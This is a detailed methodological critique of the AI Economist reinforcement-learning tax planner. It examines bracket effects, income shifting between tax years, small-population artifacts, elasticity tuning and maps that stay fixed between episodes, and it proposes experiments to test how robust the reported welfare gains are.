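Where the tax rate falls, people avoid earning close to the cutoff. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) derives the resulting gap in the distribution of incomes. People who earn just above the cutoff pay the high rate on all their income below it and gain almost nothing from the low rate. They do better by working less and earning well below the cutoff, or by working more and earning well above it. If the rate falls from 50% to 10% at 160 coins, the elasticity is again 1, and utility rises in proportion to after-tax income, then nobody earns between 114 and 206 coins.

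That gap covers the entire bracket from 160 to 204 coins, which may be one reason so many incomes fell in the next bracket up. A rate increase at 510 coins, like the one in the 2020 schedule, would also keep incomes out of the top bracket. This is only a possible explanation, because the example simplifies the rates and utility. The published counts group incomes by bracket, so they cannot show a pile-up at 39 coins or a gap around 160, but a histogram in steps of a few coins would.

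Simulated agents observe the current tax rates and the marginal rate at the income they have earned so far, which helps them adjust their income to the bracket cutoffs. In the 2020 experiment with paid participants, Zheng and colleagues similarly showed players their current tax rate and how many more houses it would be profitable to build that tax year. Few taxpayers have a running count like this, so incomes may follow the cutoffs more closely in the simulation than in a real economy.

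### Income in lumps

An agent that earns money by building houses often cannot stop exactly at a bracket cutoff, because each house pays a fixed sum. In the 2020 version, the four agents received 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. At the scale used for the brackets, each house is equivalent to a single wage payment of 11,300 to 22,200 dollars.

When income comes in lumps of this size, the exact position of a cutoff matters. In a hypothetical example, an agent gathers its own materials and receives 13.3 coins per house, so a third house raises its income from 26.6 to 39.9 coins. If the rate is 10% up to 39 coins and 50% above, only the last 0.9 coins fall in the higher bracket, and the tax on the third house is 1.7 coins. If the cutoff were at 30 coins, the tax would be 5.3 coins, about three times as much, and the agent might not build the house. Moving the cutoff could therefore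 change the behaviour of a quarter of the simulated population, whereas in a large population with smoothly spread incomes it would change the marginal rate only for the few people who earn between 30 and 39 coins.

The planner cannot move the bracket cutoffs, but it can choose rates that suit the house payments that happen to straddle them. These payments are the same in every episode, so rates that fit them in one episode also fit in the next, and training reinforces those rates. Welfare gained this way would be an artifact, because people in real economies are not paid in four fixed lump sums.

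The effect is probably limited, because agents can also adjust their income in smaller steps by selling one more or one fewer unit of wood or stone, for at most 10 coins, and can reduce their taxable income by buying materials. For a builder who earns 300 coins a year, a house that pays 22.2 coins is about 7% of income. The effect should be strongest for an agent who builds a few houses a year. The agent who earns 16.5 coins per house may be one of these, since in an example episode without taxes it built several houses early and then switched to gathering and selling.

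### Moving income between tax years

Zheng and colleagues call it tax gaming when an agent earns different amounts in different years to pay less tax. They distinguish it from tax evasion, which is impossible in the simulation because agents cannot hide income. An agent can game its taxes by holding materials back for the next year or by buying more of them late in a year when it has earned a lot.

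Whether shifting income between years lowers an agent's total tax depends on how the rates change with income. In the constructed example below, an agent earns 320 coins over two years, either evenly or unevenly. The table gives its total tax under two schedules, each with one rate up to 39 coins, a second from 39 to 160 and a third above 160.

| Income in the two years | Tax with rates of 10%, 50% and 10% | Tax with rates of 10%, 20% and 50% |
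|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 coins | 128.8 | 56.2 |
| 20 and 300 coins | 80.4 | 100.1 |

Under the schedule with a high middle rate, uneven earnings save the agent 48.4 coins in tax, because it passes once instead of twice through the middle band, which is 121 coins wide and taxed at an extra 40 percentage points. Under the rising schedule, the same pattern adds 43.9 coins of tax, because the agent leaves most of the low-rate brackets unused in one year and pays 50% on much of its income in the other. In general, uneven incomes lower total tax where marginal rates fall with income and raise it where marginal rates rise.

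A schedule with its highest rate in the middle therefore affects rich and poor agents differently. Under the 10%, 50% and 10% schedule, an agent that averages 50 coins a year pays 18.8 coins in tax over two years if it earns evenly, but 34.4 if it earns nothing in one year and 100 coins in the other. Earning everything in alternate years saves tax only for agents that average more than about 100 coins a year. This fits the published result that the agents that learned to do it had high incomes.

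In an example episode from the 2020 preprint, the most skilled agent alternates between years of high and low income. To measure the effect more widely, Zheng and colleagues compared the tax that agents paid with the tax they would have owed if they had earned their average income every year. They found that agents paid less under the learned schedule, and they observed no tax gaming under the US-style one. In a blog post about the 2020 system, Salesforce AI Research attributes the gaming to rates that fall as income rises, which both the Saez tax and the learned schedule have.

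The measured savings are weaker evidence of strategy than they appear. When rates fall as income rises, any variation in income between years reduces total tax, even if it happens only because little wood grew back one year. When rates rise with income, the same variation increases total tax, so agents would save nothing under the US-style schedule even if their incomes varied just as much. A better comparison would measure how much each agent's income varies from year to year under each schedule. The regular alternation in the example episode is stronger evidence of strategy, because chance would rarely produce it.

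The US-style schedule also has constant rates, while the learned planner can change its rates every year. Agents might delay income simply because this year's rates are high, whatever the shape of the schedule. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues (2020) also saw tax gaming under the Saez tax, whose rates come from a large pool of past incomes and should therefore change little from year to year.

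### Does tax gaming help or hurt the planner?

Zheng and colleagues found that tax gaming and tax revenue tended to rise together under every policy they studied. The learned planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected the most overall. They conclude that the planner improves welfare even though agents try to avoid tax.

The planner may also do well partly because of those efforts. Under the schedule of 10%, 50% and 10%, an agent that earns a steady 150 coins a year keeps half of each additional coin. If it alternates between low and high years, it does most of its work when it can keep 90%. The government loses revenue, but the agent has more reason to work and output rises. A planner that maximises equality times productivity could score higher as a result, and training would then reinforce a high middle rate that the best builder pays only every other year. The link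 between gaming and revenue fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which higher taxes raise more money and make avoidance more worthwhile.

Real taxpayers also delay bonuses and choose when to sell assets, and annual taxation gives them the same incentive as in the table. Income shifting is therefore a reasonable prediction for any tax with falling rates. But how much income agents shift depends on how easy it is, and it is easier in the simulation than in life.

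Agents in Gather-Trade-Build lose very little by shifting income between tax years. The parameters that Zheng and colleagues list include no storage charge or spoilage for wood and stone. Agents do not need food or housing, so a year with an income of 20 coins causes them no hardship, whereas a real family would need savings or a loan.

In Gather-Trade-Build, utility falls in proportion to total labour, so an agent who works twice as hard one year and rests the next loses no more utility from labour than one who works steadily. In the one-step economy from the same paper, the utility lost to labour rises with the 3.5th power of hours worked, so doubling the hours multiplies the loss by about 11. If that rule applied to each tax year in Gather-Trade-Build, an agent alternating between double work and none would lose more than five times as much utility from labour as one working steadily.

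Discounting discourages agents from waiting. Their discount factor makes a reward worth 18% less if it arrives a full tax year later, which is equivalent to an interest rate of 22% a year. They therefore lose more by waiting than most taxpayers do. Waiting is still worthwhile when the difference in tax rates is large. If labour is ignored, an agent would wait nearly 300 steps to keep 90% of a coin instead of 50%. The length of the year sets a firmer limit, because each agent can take only one action per step and a year has only 100 steps.

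On balance, the published design supports the prediction that falling tax rates encourage uneven incomes, but the amount of income shifting in the simulation does not reliably indicate how much would occur in a real economy. Any part of the planner's gain that depends on the simulated amount is likely to be an artifact.

### Checks on brackets and tax years

In a frozen test, the experimenter moves every cutoff by 5 or 10 coins. This also changes how much tax everyone pays, so the experimenter should apply the new cutoffs to the baselines too and test moves in both directions. A change in the overall tax burden would tend to raise the planner's lead over the baselines in one direction and lower it in the other. If the lead fell sharply in both directions, that would suggest the rates had been fitted to particular houses.

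A test that involves retraining can draw new bracket cutoffs at random for every episode. In the published setup, the agents observe the tax rates but not the cutoffs, which never change, so the experimenter would need to add the cutoffs to what both the agents and the planner observe. Otherwise, welfare could fall just because agents no longer know what they will owe.

In the experiment with human players, Zheng and colleagues divided the cutoffs by three because people earned less than the simulated agents, and they wanted each bracket to hold roughly the same share of incomes as before. This preserved the fit between rates and incomes, so the experiment was not a test for artifacts, which would need to disturb that fit.

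Splitting each of the seven tax brackets in two cannot lower the best achievable welfare, since the planner can still give both halves the same rate. If the planner scores worse after retraining, the search has probably become too hard, because fourteen brackets allow about 3 × 10¹⁸ schedules. The useful results are whether the highest rates still apply to incomes between 39 and 160 coins and whether the planner's lead over the Saez tax shrinks. A smaller lead would suggest that averaging over seven wide brackets had hurt the Saez tax's performance. More brackets would not make the simulation less realistic, as the US income tax had 24 different rates in 1963.

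**Using finer rates.** The simplest test, which needs no new planner, is to raise or lower each learned rate by 2 points and let the agents readapt. Welfare should change only slightly. A large change would mean that some agent's decision, such as whether to build one more house, depends on a very small difference in tax. Retraining with continuous rates would then show whether the planner finds a similar schedule without the grid.

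The simulation could randomly vary the payment for each house by up to 20% around the agent's usual amount. Average income per house would stay the same, but yearly incomes would no longer fall on the same few values in every episode. If the gain persisted, it would not depend on how the income from whole houses lines up with the bracket cutoffs.

An experimenter could discourage agents from shifting income between tax years by making stored materials spoil. If each stored set had a 1% chance of spoiling at every step, about 40% of the sets would be lost over 50 steps. Together with discounting, this loss would cancel the advantage of a 10% tax rate over a 50% one. The experimenter could instead charge every agent a small living cost at each step, or increase the disutility of labour as an agent works more within a year. These changes affect output under any tax, so they should be applied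 to the baselines too.

One check is to average income over several years, which removes the reward for uneven incomes but leaves storage and labour unchanged. The simulation would tax each agent as if it had earned its average income in every year so far, then subtract the tax it had already paid. In the example with rates of 10%, 50% and 10%, the agent who earns 20 and then 300 coins would pay 2 coins after the first year and 126.8 after the second. The total is 128.8, the same as for an agent who earns 160 coins twice.

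The outcome would help separate the two accounts of tax gaming. If the planner's lead over the baselines grows when shifting income no longer lowers an agent's tax, gaming had been reducing the planner's revenue, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. If the lead shrinks, part of the gain came from letting the most productive agent avoid the middle rate. The Saez tax also rewards uneven incomes in this economy, so the experimenter should retune it under averaging and report the change in each policy's welfare as well as the difference between them.

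## Economies with only a few agents

Gather-Trade-Build has four or ten agents, and taxes work differently among so few agents than among millions. Each agent gets back a noticeable share of its own tax, a tax bracket may contain only one agent or none, and a single agent may buy most of the wood and stone for sale. Zheng and colleagues point out that specialisation and tax gaming appear even with so few agents, but this doesn't show that the planner's gain would be the same in a larger population.

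### Getting back a share of one's own tax

The simulation pays out all tax revenue in equal shares, so each of N agents receives 1/N of the tax it has just paid. An agent who earns one more coin in a bracket with rate τ pays τ and gets τ/N back. Its effective marginal rate is therefore

τ × (1 − 1/N)

A nominal tax rate of 50% acts like a rate of 37.5% with four agents and 45% with ten. With millions of taxpayers, the difference would be negligible.

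This discount changes which tax rate raises the most money. In a constructed example, all agents earn the same wage and their labour equals one minus the effective rate, τ(1 − 1/N). Revenue per agent is then τ × (1 − τ(1 − 1/N)), which is highest when τ = N / (2(N − 1)). The same calculation works for the one-step economy, where the published disutility of labour implies that hours worked are proportional to the share of income kept raised to the power 0.4.

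| Agents | Effective rate when the posted rate is 50% | Revenue-maximising rate, constructed example | Revenue-maximising rate, one-step economy's labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 45% | 56% | 79% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 51% | 72% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | 71% |

Zheng and colleagues ran the one-step economy with 100 agents, so the discount barely affected that test. With four agents, a planner that maximised revenue would have chosen a rate of about 95%. An economist who applied that rate to a large population would have overshot the best rate by 24 points.

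The discount also makes extreme redistribution less damaging. At a posted rate of 100%, everyone gains the same number of coins over the year, however much they earned, so in a large population nobody would have a reason to work. But an agent in a group of four still keeps a quarter of each coin it earns, and in the constructed example it does a quarter of the work it would do untaxed.

However, the discount gives the planner no new way to raise welfare. Suppose the simulation divided each agent's tax among only the other N − 1 agents, and the planner multiplied all its rates by 1 − 1/N. Every agent would gain or lose the same number of coins as before and have the same incentives. If the planner chooses its own rates, the discount therefore only rescales them, and it misleads only readers who take the learned rates literally.

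Sharing out tax revenue among only a few agents weakens the baseline taxes. With four agents, the top US-style rate of 37% acts like about 28%, so that schedule redistributes less than it would in a large population. The Saez tax is less affected, because Zheng and colleagues tuned its elasticity, and a lower elasticity raises every rate. But one elasticity cannot correct all the rates. To offset the effect with four agents, rates of 20% and 60% would have to become about 27% and 80%, but an elasticity low enough to turn 60% into 80% would also turn 20% into 40%. Some of the planner's lead over both baselines could therefore come from the way the simulation shares out revenue.

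### Brackets in which nobody earns

The Saez formula shows why gaps between incomes matter. For each income z it gives the marginal rate

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α·e)

Imagine raising the rate slightly in a narrow band of incomes around z. Everyone who earns more than z then pays a little more tax. G is the average welfare weight of these higher earners, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. The difference 1 − G is therefore the welfare gained by taking one coin from them and sharing it equally among everybody. Against this gain stands the response of people whose incomes fall inside the band, who now have less reason to earn more. Their elasticity e measures how strongly they respond, and α measures how much taxable income is at stake:

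α = z × f(z) / (1 − F(z))

Here f(z) is the density of incomes at z, and 1 − F(z) is the share of people who earn more than z. The formula gives the rate at which the extra tax from higher earners is worth as much as the revenue lost inside the band.

α is close to zero in income ranges where few agents fall, and the best tax rate there is close to 100%. With 1 − G = 0.5 and e = 1, an α of 1.5 gives a rate of 25% and an α of 0.1 gives 83%. In a country with millions of taxpayers, somebody earns almost every amount up to very high incomes, so α rarely comes near zero. With four agents, wide ranges of income may be empty. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues replaced a continuous distribution of skills with four fixed values, one for each quarter of the distribution, so no agent's skill falls between those of the best and second-best builders.

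In a constructed example of how a planner could use such a gap, three agents earn 100, 120 and 140 coins a year and the fourth earns 300. The planner sets a rate of 100% on the bracket from 160 to 204 coins and 0% everywhere else. The richest agent pays 44 coins, and every agent receives 11. The tax doesn't change how much any agent keeps from earning one more coin, because no agent's income is in the taxed bracket. If the agents keep working as before, equality times productivity rises from 453 to 497. This is an increase of almost 10%, about as large as the gains reported for the learned planner.

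Economists call this a lump-sum tax because the amount does not depend on how much the person works. A government that could charge each person a lump sum according to ability would avoid most of the harm that income taxes do to incentives. Real governments cannot observe ability, so they tax income instead. Zheng and colleagues describe their taxes as anonymous, and their planner does not observe skills either. But if only one agent ever earns more than 160 coins, a bracket just above that amount is in effect a personal charge on that agent. In a large population, the same bracket would contain many people, and a 100% rate would remove their reason to earn more.

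The learned schedule, with its high rates between 39 and 160 coins, would work in the same way on an agent who always earns more than 160. In practice, some incomes do fall in the gaps. Incomes vary from year to year, and Zheng and colleagues note that one agent may report incomes in several brackets within a single episode. Even a few incomes in a gap greatly change the rate the formula gives. Four agents report 40 incomes over ten tax years. Suppose the richest agent earns all ten incomes above 160 coins, with 1 − G = 0.5 and e = 1 as before. If none of the ten falls between 160 and 204 coins, the best rate in that bracket is 100%. If one does, the best rate is about 53%, and if three do, it is about 25%.

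The Saez baseline can also benefit from gaps between agents' incomes, because Zheng and colleagues compute α from the incomes agents report. Gaps should therefore help both policies relative to the US-style schedule, and they add to the planner's lead over the Saez tax only if the planner uses them better. It could, because it learns from what four particular agents do, while the Saez formula assumes small responses by people spread smoothly along the income scale.

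The top bracket depends on a single agent in another way. For incomes above 510 coins, the baseline replaces α with m / (m − 510), where m is the average income in the bracket. If the best builder is the only agent in this bracket and averages 530 coins, this term is 26.5 and the rate is about 2%, again with 1 − G = 0.5 and e = 1. If the builder is productive enough to average 700 coins, the term is 3.7 and the rate is 12%, about six times as high.

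### One main buyer of wood and stone

In textbook models of competitive markets, each trader is too small to affect the price. This is not true of the four-agent economy. In the 2020 preprint's example episode without taxes, one agent gathers wood, another gathers stone, and a third, the most skilled, does nearly all the building after the fourth switches to gathering. For much of the episode, each material has one or two sellers and one important buyer.

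The published parameters show how much room this leaves for bargaining. Suppose a builder holds 500 coins and receives 22.2 coins per house. After accounting for the labour of building and trading, the builder gains from a house if its wood and stone together cost less than about 13 coins. If two gatherers each hold 100 coins and need three moves to collect a unit, they need about 5 coins in total to make up for the labour of gathering and selling one wood and one stone. Any combined price between 5 and 13 coins therefore leaves all three better off. Competition among many builders and gatherers would narrow that range, but with so few, the price depends on the bargaining habits the agents happen to learn.

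A tax on the builder lowers the top of the price range. At a posted rate of 40%, which is effectively 30% here, the most the builder can pay for a set of materials falls from about 13 coins to about 9. If the agents had been trading at 12 coins, they must lower the price or stop trading, but a price of 7 coins can stay the same. The effect of the tax on the gatherers therefore depends on how the agents had been splitting the proceeds.

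The measured results fit this account. A higher tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins led the best builder to buy fewer materials. The average price of materials and the number of trades then fell, which is how the tax affected the two least skilled agents. Trade volume was also highest under the learned taxes, and it rose and fell with tax revenue, average income and equality. The planner's gain therefore probably depends on the market for wood and stone.

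Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a real interaction between people, which is plausible because a tax on employers or rich customers can hurt the poorer people who sell to them in any economy. The small market could also explain at least part of the effect. A single dominant buyer can lower the price by buying less, and a tax may change how far that buyer can profitably cut back. One buyer among thousands has no such influence, although a tax on all of them would still reduce demand. Enlarging the economy could separate the two explanations, because demand would still fall but each buyer would have less influence over the price.

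An agent in a group of four might also influence the tax rates, because its income is one of only four that the planner observes. It could earn less this year to bring about lower rates next year. This influence seems unimportant in Gather-Trade-Build, because Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the planner does just as well when it observes nothing. It could matter for a planner that responds to its data.

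### Why the best elasticity was 3

Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.87 with a standard regression, after training agents under a series of flat taxes and measuring how total income changed with the share of income that people keep. But when they searched for the elasticity that gives the Saez tax its best welfare, using three random seeds for each candidate, they got about 3 under both welfare measures. With 1 − G = 0.5 and α = 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 28% to 10%.

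The paper names interactions between agents, which the formula ignores, as a key factor in this mismatch. If a tax on the best builder also reduces the gatherers' incomes, it costs more than the builder's own lost income, and using a higher elasticity partly corrects for this. But the mismatch could also come from the small size of the market, where the gatherers depend heavily on one customer.

Neither explanation is complete. The regression used the total income of all agents, so it already includes any output lost when one agent's response reduces another's work. A lower price for wood moves coins from seller to buyer and leaves the total unchanged. The regression does not show who bears the loss, which matters because both welfare measures penalise losses by the poor. It also does not show how the effects differ between brackets, because a flat tax changes every rate at once.

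The best-performing elasticity also compensates for errors unrelated to interactions. Saez's formula is for an economy with a single decision, where welfare is a weighted sum of utilities. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents shift income between years, and welfare is equality times productivity, which is not a sum of utilities. Because the elasticity was tuned to maximize welfare, its value of 3 reflects all these differences together and does not measure how strongly people respond to taxes.

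The discount on one's own tax cannot explain the mismatch, because it works in the opposite direction. In the example where labour equals one minus the effective rate, the elasticity measured against the posted rate, at the revenue-maximising rate, is 1 in a very large population and 0.5 with four agents. The discount alone would therefore lead to a lower elasticity and higher taxes. The estimate of 0.87 should already include this effect, since it also came from posted rates in the four-agent economy. Something else must have raised the best value to 3.

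### Four agents against ten

Zheng and colleagues trained planners for economies of four and ten agents on the Open-Quadrant layout, which has four connected regions. The planner's lead over the Saez tax was smaller with ten agents than with four on both welfare measures.

| | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in inverse-income-weighted utility | over 8% | over 2% |
| Gain in equality times productivity | over 12% | over 8.6% |
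| Share of an agent's own tax that it gets back | 25% | 10% |
| Squares on the map | 625 | 1,600 |
| Largest part of the map an agent sees at once | 19% | 8% |

If having few agents had inflated the gain, we would expect it to shrink as agents were added, and it does on both measures. Going from four agents to ten lowers 1/N by 60%, so both gains would have fallen by 60% if they were entirely proportional to 1/N. Instead, the first fell by about 75% and the second by only about 28%.

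The comparison does not isolate population size, because the map changed too. Space per agent stayed almost the same, at 156 and 160 squares, but an agent on the larger map may have to walk further for materials and sees a smaller share of the map. The ten agents have ten skill levels instead of four, and two or three of them start in each region instead of one. Each round of training also produces two and a half times as much experience for the agents' shared network, but the same amount for the planner. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the economy's parameters so that incomes with four agents roughly matched US incomes, but did not do so for ten.

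With four agents, the planner learned similar tax schedules whichever welfare measure it maximised, but with ten, the two schedules differed, especially for incomes between 9 and 160 coins. The schedule for equality times productivity had lower rates overall. Some of the four-agent schedule therefore reflects that particular economy rather than a general rule about taxes.

The equality measure also depends on population size. The Gini index of N agents cannot exceed (N − 1)/N, so Zheng and colleagues multiply it by N/(N − 1) to let equality reach zero. This correction makes sense if the four agents are the whole society, but it overstates inequality if each agent represents a quarter of a large population. In the earlier example of three agents with 100 coins and one with 500, heavier taxes raised equality times productivity by 50%. If each agent represented a thousand people, the same change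 would raise the product by only 20%, because equality before the tax would be 0.625 instead of 0.5. A planner with four agents therefore has a stronger incentive to redistribute than one with a large population and the same distribution of coins.

### Results from larger populations

Later models have many more agents, but their results do not establish how the planner's gain changes with population size. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government together in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The consumers choose where to work and what to buy, the firms set prices and wages, and the government taxes wages and profits and pays the revenue to consumers. Curry and colleagues report that a learned government can achieve higher welfare than fixed policies. If the revenue were divided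 equally among the 100 consumers, each would get back only 1% of the tax it paid.

That economy still has only ten firms, each selling its own product. A consumer who wants a particular product has one supplier, so a firm may keep some power over its price however many consumers there are. Curry and colleagues also found a range of stable outcomes in versions of the model with an export market, and used best-response tests to check their stability. Where several outcomes are possible, a change in population size may move the economy from one to another, and a single training run for each size would not reveal this.

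*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varies the number of households while keeping the rest of the economy the same. With 10 to 500 identical households, the most reliable learning algorithm reached nearly the same reward regardless of the number. In a version with 9 to 529 households that differed in productivity, the best reward approached a limit as the population grew.

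These results are reassuring about the households' behaviour, but they say little about bargaining. The model has no market in which people post offers. A formula sets wages and interest rates as if competition were perfect. A household can still affect them by saving, since more capital lowers the interest rate and raises wages. From the published equations, the effect of this price change on the household's own income is proportional to

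(1/n) × (its share of labour − its share of capital)

where both shares are relative to the average household. For an average household the two shares are equal, so what it loses in interest it gains in wages, whatever the value of n. A wood gatherer in Gather-Trade-Build has no such offset when the price of wood falls.

Montagnani and colleagues extended the comparison to 100,000 households. The larger economy had the same main features as one with 200, including the general shape of the wealth distribution and the decline in spending rates as wealth rises, but it had less random variation. A straight line explained over 99% of the variation in the next period's total capital with 200 households and practically all of it with 100,000. They conclude that 200 households are enough for most experiments with this model. The model has no tax planner, so the result concerns the economy a planner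 would face, not the planner's gain.

Other projects have enlarged tax simulations. *EconGym* (2025), a test bed for economic policy tasks, lists 10 agents for the AI Economist and 100 for EconoJax, a faster version of the same economy. The scaling experiment in *LLM Economist* used 3 to 1,000 simulated workers and measured computing speed and time to convergence. A simulation that runs quickly with 1,000 workers may still give a different gain than it does with 3.

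### Enlarging the economy without changing the map

The simplest way to vary population size alone is to copy the whole economy. The experimenter would make k copies of the original map, each with its own four agents, wood and stone, and connect them through one shared market. This works in Gather-Trade-Build because agents can trade without standing near each other. Walking distances, skills and materials per agent would stay the same, but more builders and gatherers would compete. If the agents observe the number of open offers, the experimenter should divide those counts by k to keep them close to the range the networks were trained on.

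Copying changes several things at once, but small variations on the design can separate them.

| Change to the four-agent economy | Discount on own tax | Gaps between skills | Influence over prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each agent's tax to the other three only | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Copy the economy, share revenue within each copy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced |
| Copy the economy, share revenue among everyone | Reduced | Unchanged | Reduced |
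| Copy the economy, share revenue among everyone, draw each skill afresh | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

The easiest of these tests is to pay each agent's tax only to the other agents. The experimenter would multiply the learned rates by three quarters, which leaves the learned policy's transfers unchanged, and apply the US-style and Saez taxes at their full posted rates. If the planner's lead shrinks, part of it came from the discount on the baselines' rates. The experimenter should also retune the Saez elasticity, because the value of 3 was best under the old sharing rule.

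Fresh skills need to come from the continuous distribution, and the population must be large. If four agents get new skills in each episode, every episode still has gaps, and a planner that observes incomes could find them during the first tax year. With 100 agents, there would be few gaps to find. Drawing fresh skills also prevents the planner from overfitting its rates to the same few people, so a smaller gain would not by itself show that gaps were the cause.

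The learned network may be unusable for a frozen test in a copied economy, because its inputs include the holdings of exactly four agents. A fixed list of the average learned rates could replace it. The experimenter should first confirm that this list performs as well as the network with four agents, as the result with constant observations suggests it would.

The one-step economy is a useful comparison because it has no market. Repeating that test with four and ten agents instead of 100 would show how much the discount and the income gaps can contribute on their own.

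With gains for several population sizes, the experimenter can plot the gain against 1/N and fit a line. Sizes of 4, 8, 20, 40 and 100 would give values of 1/N from 0.25 down to 0.01, and the fitted line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the gain in a very large population. The published figures show why two sizes are not enough. A straight line through the gains for four and ten agents gives estimates of about −2% for inverse-income-weighted utility and about +6% for equality times productivity. Neither number is a forecast, because the published gains are rounded lower bounds from maps of different sizes, but the first gain could disappear in a large population while the second remains.

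Plotting results against population size requires new baselines at every size, a measure of equality without the N/(N − 1) correction, and agents that learn equally well at every size. Equal learning is not guaranteed. In the household experiments, two of the four learning algorithms became unstable in large populations, and proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used in the AI Economist, did worse with few households than with many. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. According to Montagnani and colleagues, EconoJax trains 100 agents in fifteen minutes, while the original program took several days. At that speed, ten training runs at each of five population sizes would take about half a day, not counting the time to train planners and tune baselines.

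## Fixed maps, skills and starting positions

Every training episode of the 2022 AI Economist uses the same map and the same list of skills, and an agent's skill determines where it starts. Over a billion steps, a planner trains on this small economy about a million times. The tax rates it learns may suit that economy but do badly on another map with identical rules.

### What stays the same between episodes

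Open-Quadrant, one of two layouts that Zheng and colleagues use, has four regions separated by water, with passages between them. One region contains wood and stone, one only wood, one only stone and one neither. The least skilled quarter of the agents start in the wood-only region, the next quarter in the stone-only region, the third quarter in the region with both and the most skilled quarter in the empty region.

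Split-World has ten agents and a map divided into two halves by water that nobody can cross. The upper half has wood and stone, and the lower half has only stone. The four variants differ in which agents start in the upper half. In one, the three most skilled agents start there, in another the three least skilled, and in a third the two in the middle of the skill ranking.

Episodes still vary, because the agents' actions are partly random and materials grow back at random. An empty source square has a 1% chance of producing a new unit at each step, so the average wait is 100 steps, or one tax year. Ignoring bonus units, each source square therefore supplies at most about one unit a year, so the map limits how many houses the agents can build.

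In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also used a single map, but they assigned skills and starting corners at random, so the 16% gain they reported did not depend on one pairing of skills with corners. That gain is hard to compare with the later 12%, partly because the 2020 Saez tax used an elasticity estimated by regression instead of the value that gave the best welfare.

The fixed starting positions affect who trades with whom. The best builder starts away from the materials and the two least skilled agents start beside them, so the builder has to walk to collect materials or buy them. The 2022 paper attributes specialisation entirely to differences in skill, but its methods section names access to resources as a second main driver. Agents also specialised in the 2020 experiments, where their starting corners were random, which suggests that skill differences are enough to produce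 specialisation. The fixed corners could still strengthen the link between the builder's tax and the gatherers' incomes.

### How a planner can fit a map it never observes

The 2022 planner does not observe the map. However, its reward depends on the agents' coins, and their coins depend on the map.

In a hypothetical example, a builder earns 22.2 coins per house and gathers all its own materials. With 12 wood squares in reach and plenty of stone, it can build about 12 houses a year and earn 266 coins. With 8 wood squares, it can earn only 178. The tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins therefore applies only in the first case. Training reinforces whichever rates raised welfare, so the learned schedule reflects the number of wood squares, even though the planner has no information about them.

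Zheng and colleagues left the map out of the planner's observations after finding in pilot experiments that doing so did not affect performance. This result would be expected if the map never changes, because a constant input gives the planner no new information.

The same caution applies to the finding by Gasztowtt and colleagues that the planner does just as well when it observes nothing. With one map and one list of skills, a single set of tax rates can be right in every episode. If the map varied, the planner's observations could become useful, because incomes in the first tax year would help it identify the kind of economy it was in.

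### How much the learned schedules differ

Zheng and colleagues compared the schedules from all their training runs. The runs covered 12 settings, combining six scenarios (two Open-Quadrant and four Split-World) with two welfare measures. For each pair of runs, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the two schedules' seven rates.

The median distance was 0.57 between two runs in different settings and 0.15 between two runs in the same setting. These distances correspond to differences of about 22 and 6 percentage points in every bracket. The reported ROC-AUC, which measures how well the distance separates the two kinds of pair, was 0.98. This means that a random pair from the same setting is closer than a random pair from different settings 98% of the time. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

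Many of these comparisons change more than the map. The table is derived from the published numbers of runs, which were ten for each Open-Quadrant setting and five for each Split-World setting.

| What differs between the two runs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 260 |
| Only the welfare measure | 300 |
| Only the scenario | 1,300 |
| The scenario and the welfare measure | 1,300 |

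Even a change of scenario can change the number of agents or the layout. Only 300 of the 2,900 pairs from different settings isolate the effect of which agents start where, because they compare two Split-World variants under the same welfare measure. The median of 0.57 combines all these differences.

The paper also gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰ for the difference in average distance. This exaggerates the certainty, because the 3,160 pairs come from only 80 training runs and each run appears in 79 of them. The difference is large enough to be convincing without the p-value.

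Agreement between random seeds shows only that training is repeatable, since every seed in a setting used the same map, skills and starting places.

### Who starts in the richer half

The tax schedules in Split-World depend on where the agents start. When the two most skilled agents start in the upper half of the map, Zheng and colleagues find that a planner maximising equality times productivity taxes incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When those two agents start in the lower half, it taxes the 204 to 510 range at higher rates than incomes below 84.

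There are good economic reasons for the best schedule to differ with the agents' starting positions. Agents can trade across the water, but those in the lower half can get wood only by buying it. If the three most skilled agents start in the upper half, they have both materials and need little from anyone else. If the three least skilled start there, every builder in the lower half depends on them for wood. If only the two agents in the middle of the skill ranking start there, they are the economy's only sources of wood.

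Skilled builders in the lower half buy their wood from less skilled agents, so a heavy tax on the builders should also reduce the sellers' incomes. This is a reason to tax high incomes at a lower rate, but the learned rate is higher.

One possible explanation is the training method. Zheng and colleagues give the planner a bonus for keeping its choices partly random, so that it continues to explore. If no agent earns enough to reach a bracket, the rate there has no effect on welfare, so the bonus pushes the planner towards choosing all the available rates equally often, which averages about 50%. Such a rate would look high beside low rates elsewhere and appear with every seed, but it would have no economic meaning. The published counts of incomes by bracket cover only the four-agent economy, so they cannot confirm or rule this out.

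### Adaptable method or map-specific rates?

Zheng and colleagues see the differences between schedules as evidence that their framework is adaptable. The welfare results support this, since a newly trained planner beat all the baselines in all 12 settings. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the US-style schedule on equality times productivity, in the Split-World variant with the two middle agents in the upper half.

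We would also expect the same results if each schedule works well only on its own map. Both readings can be true, because the first is about the training method and the second is about the rates it produces. Even if the method finds good rates for any map after a billion steps of training, the rates it finds for one map may fail on every other map.

Fitting a tax policy to one place can make sense, since a schedule for Norway should suit Norway's industries and workforce. But the Gather-Trade-Build maps do not represent any country, so a schedule tailored to one of them is useful only if some of what the planner learned applies more widely.

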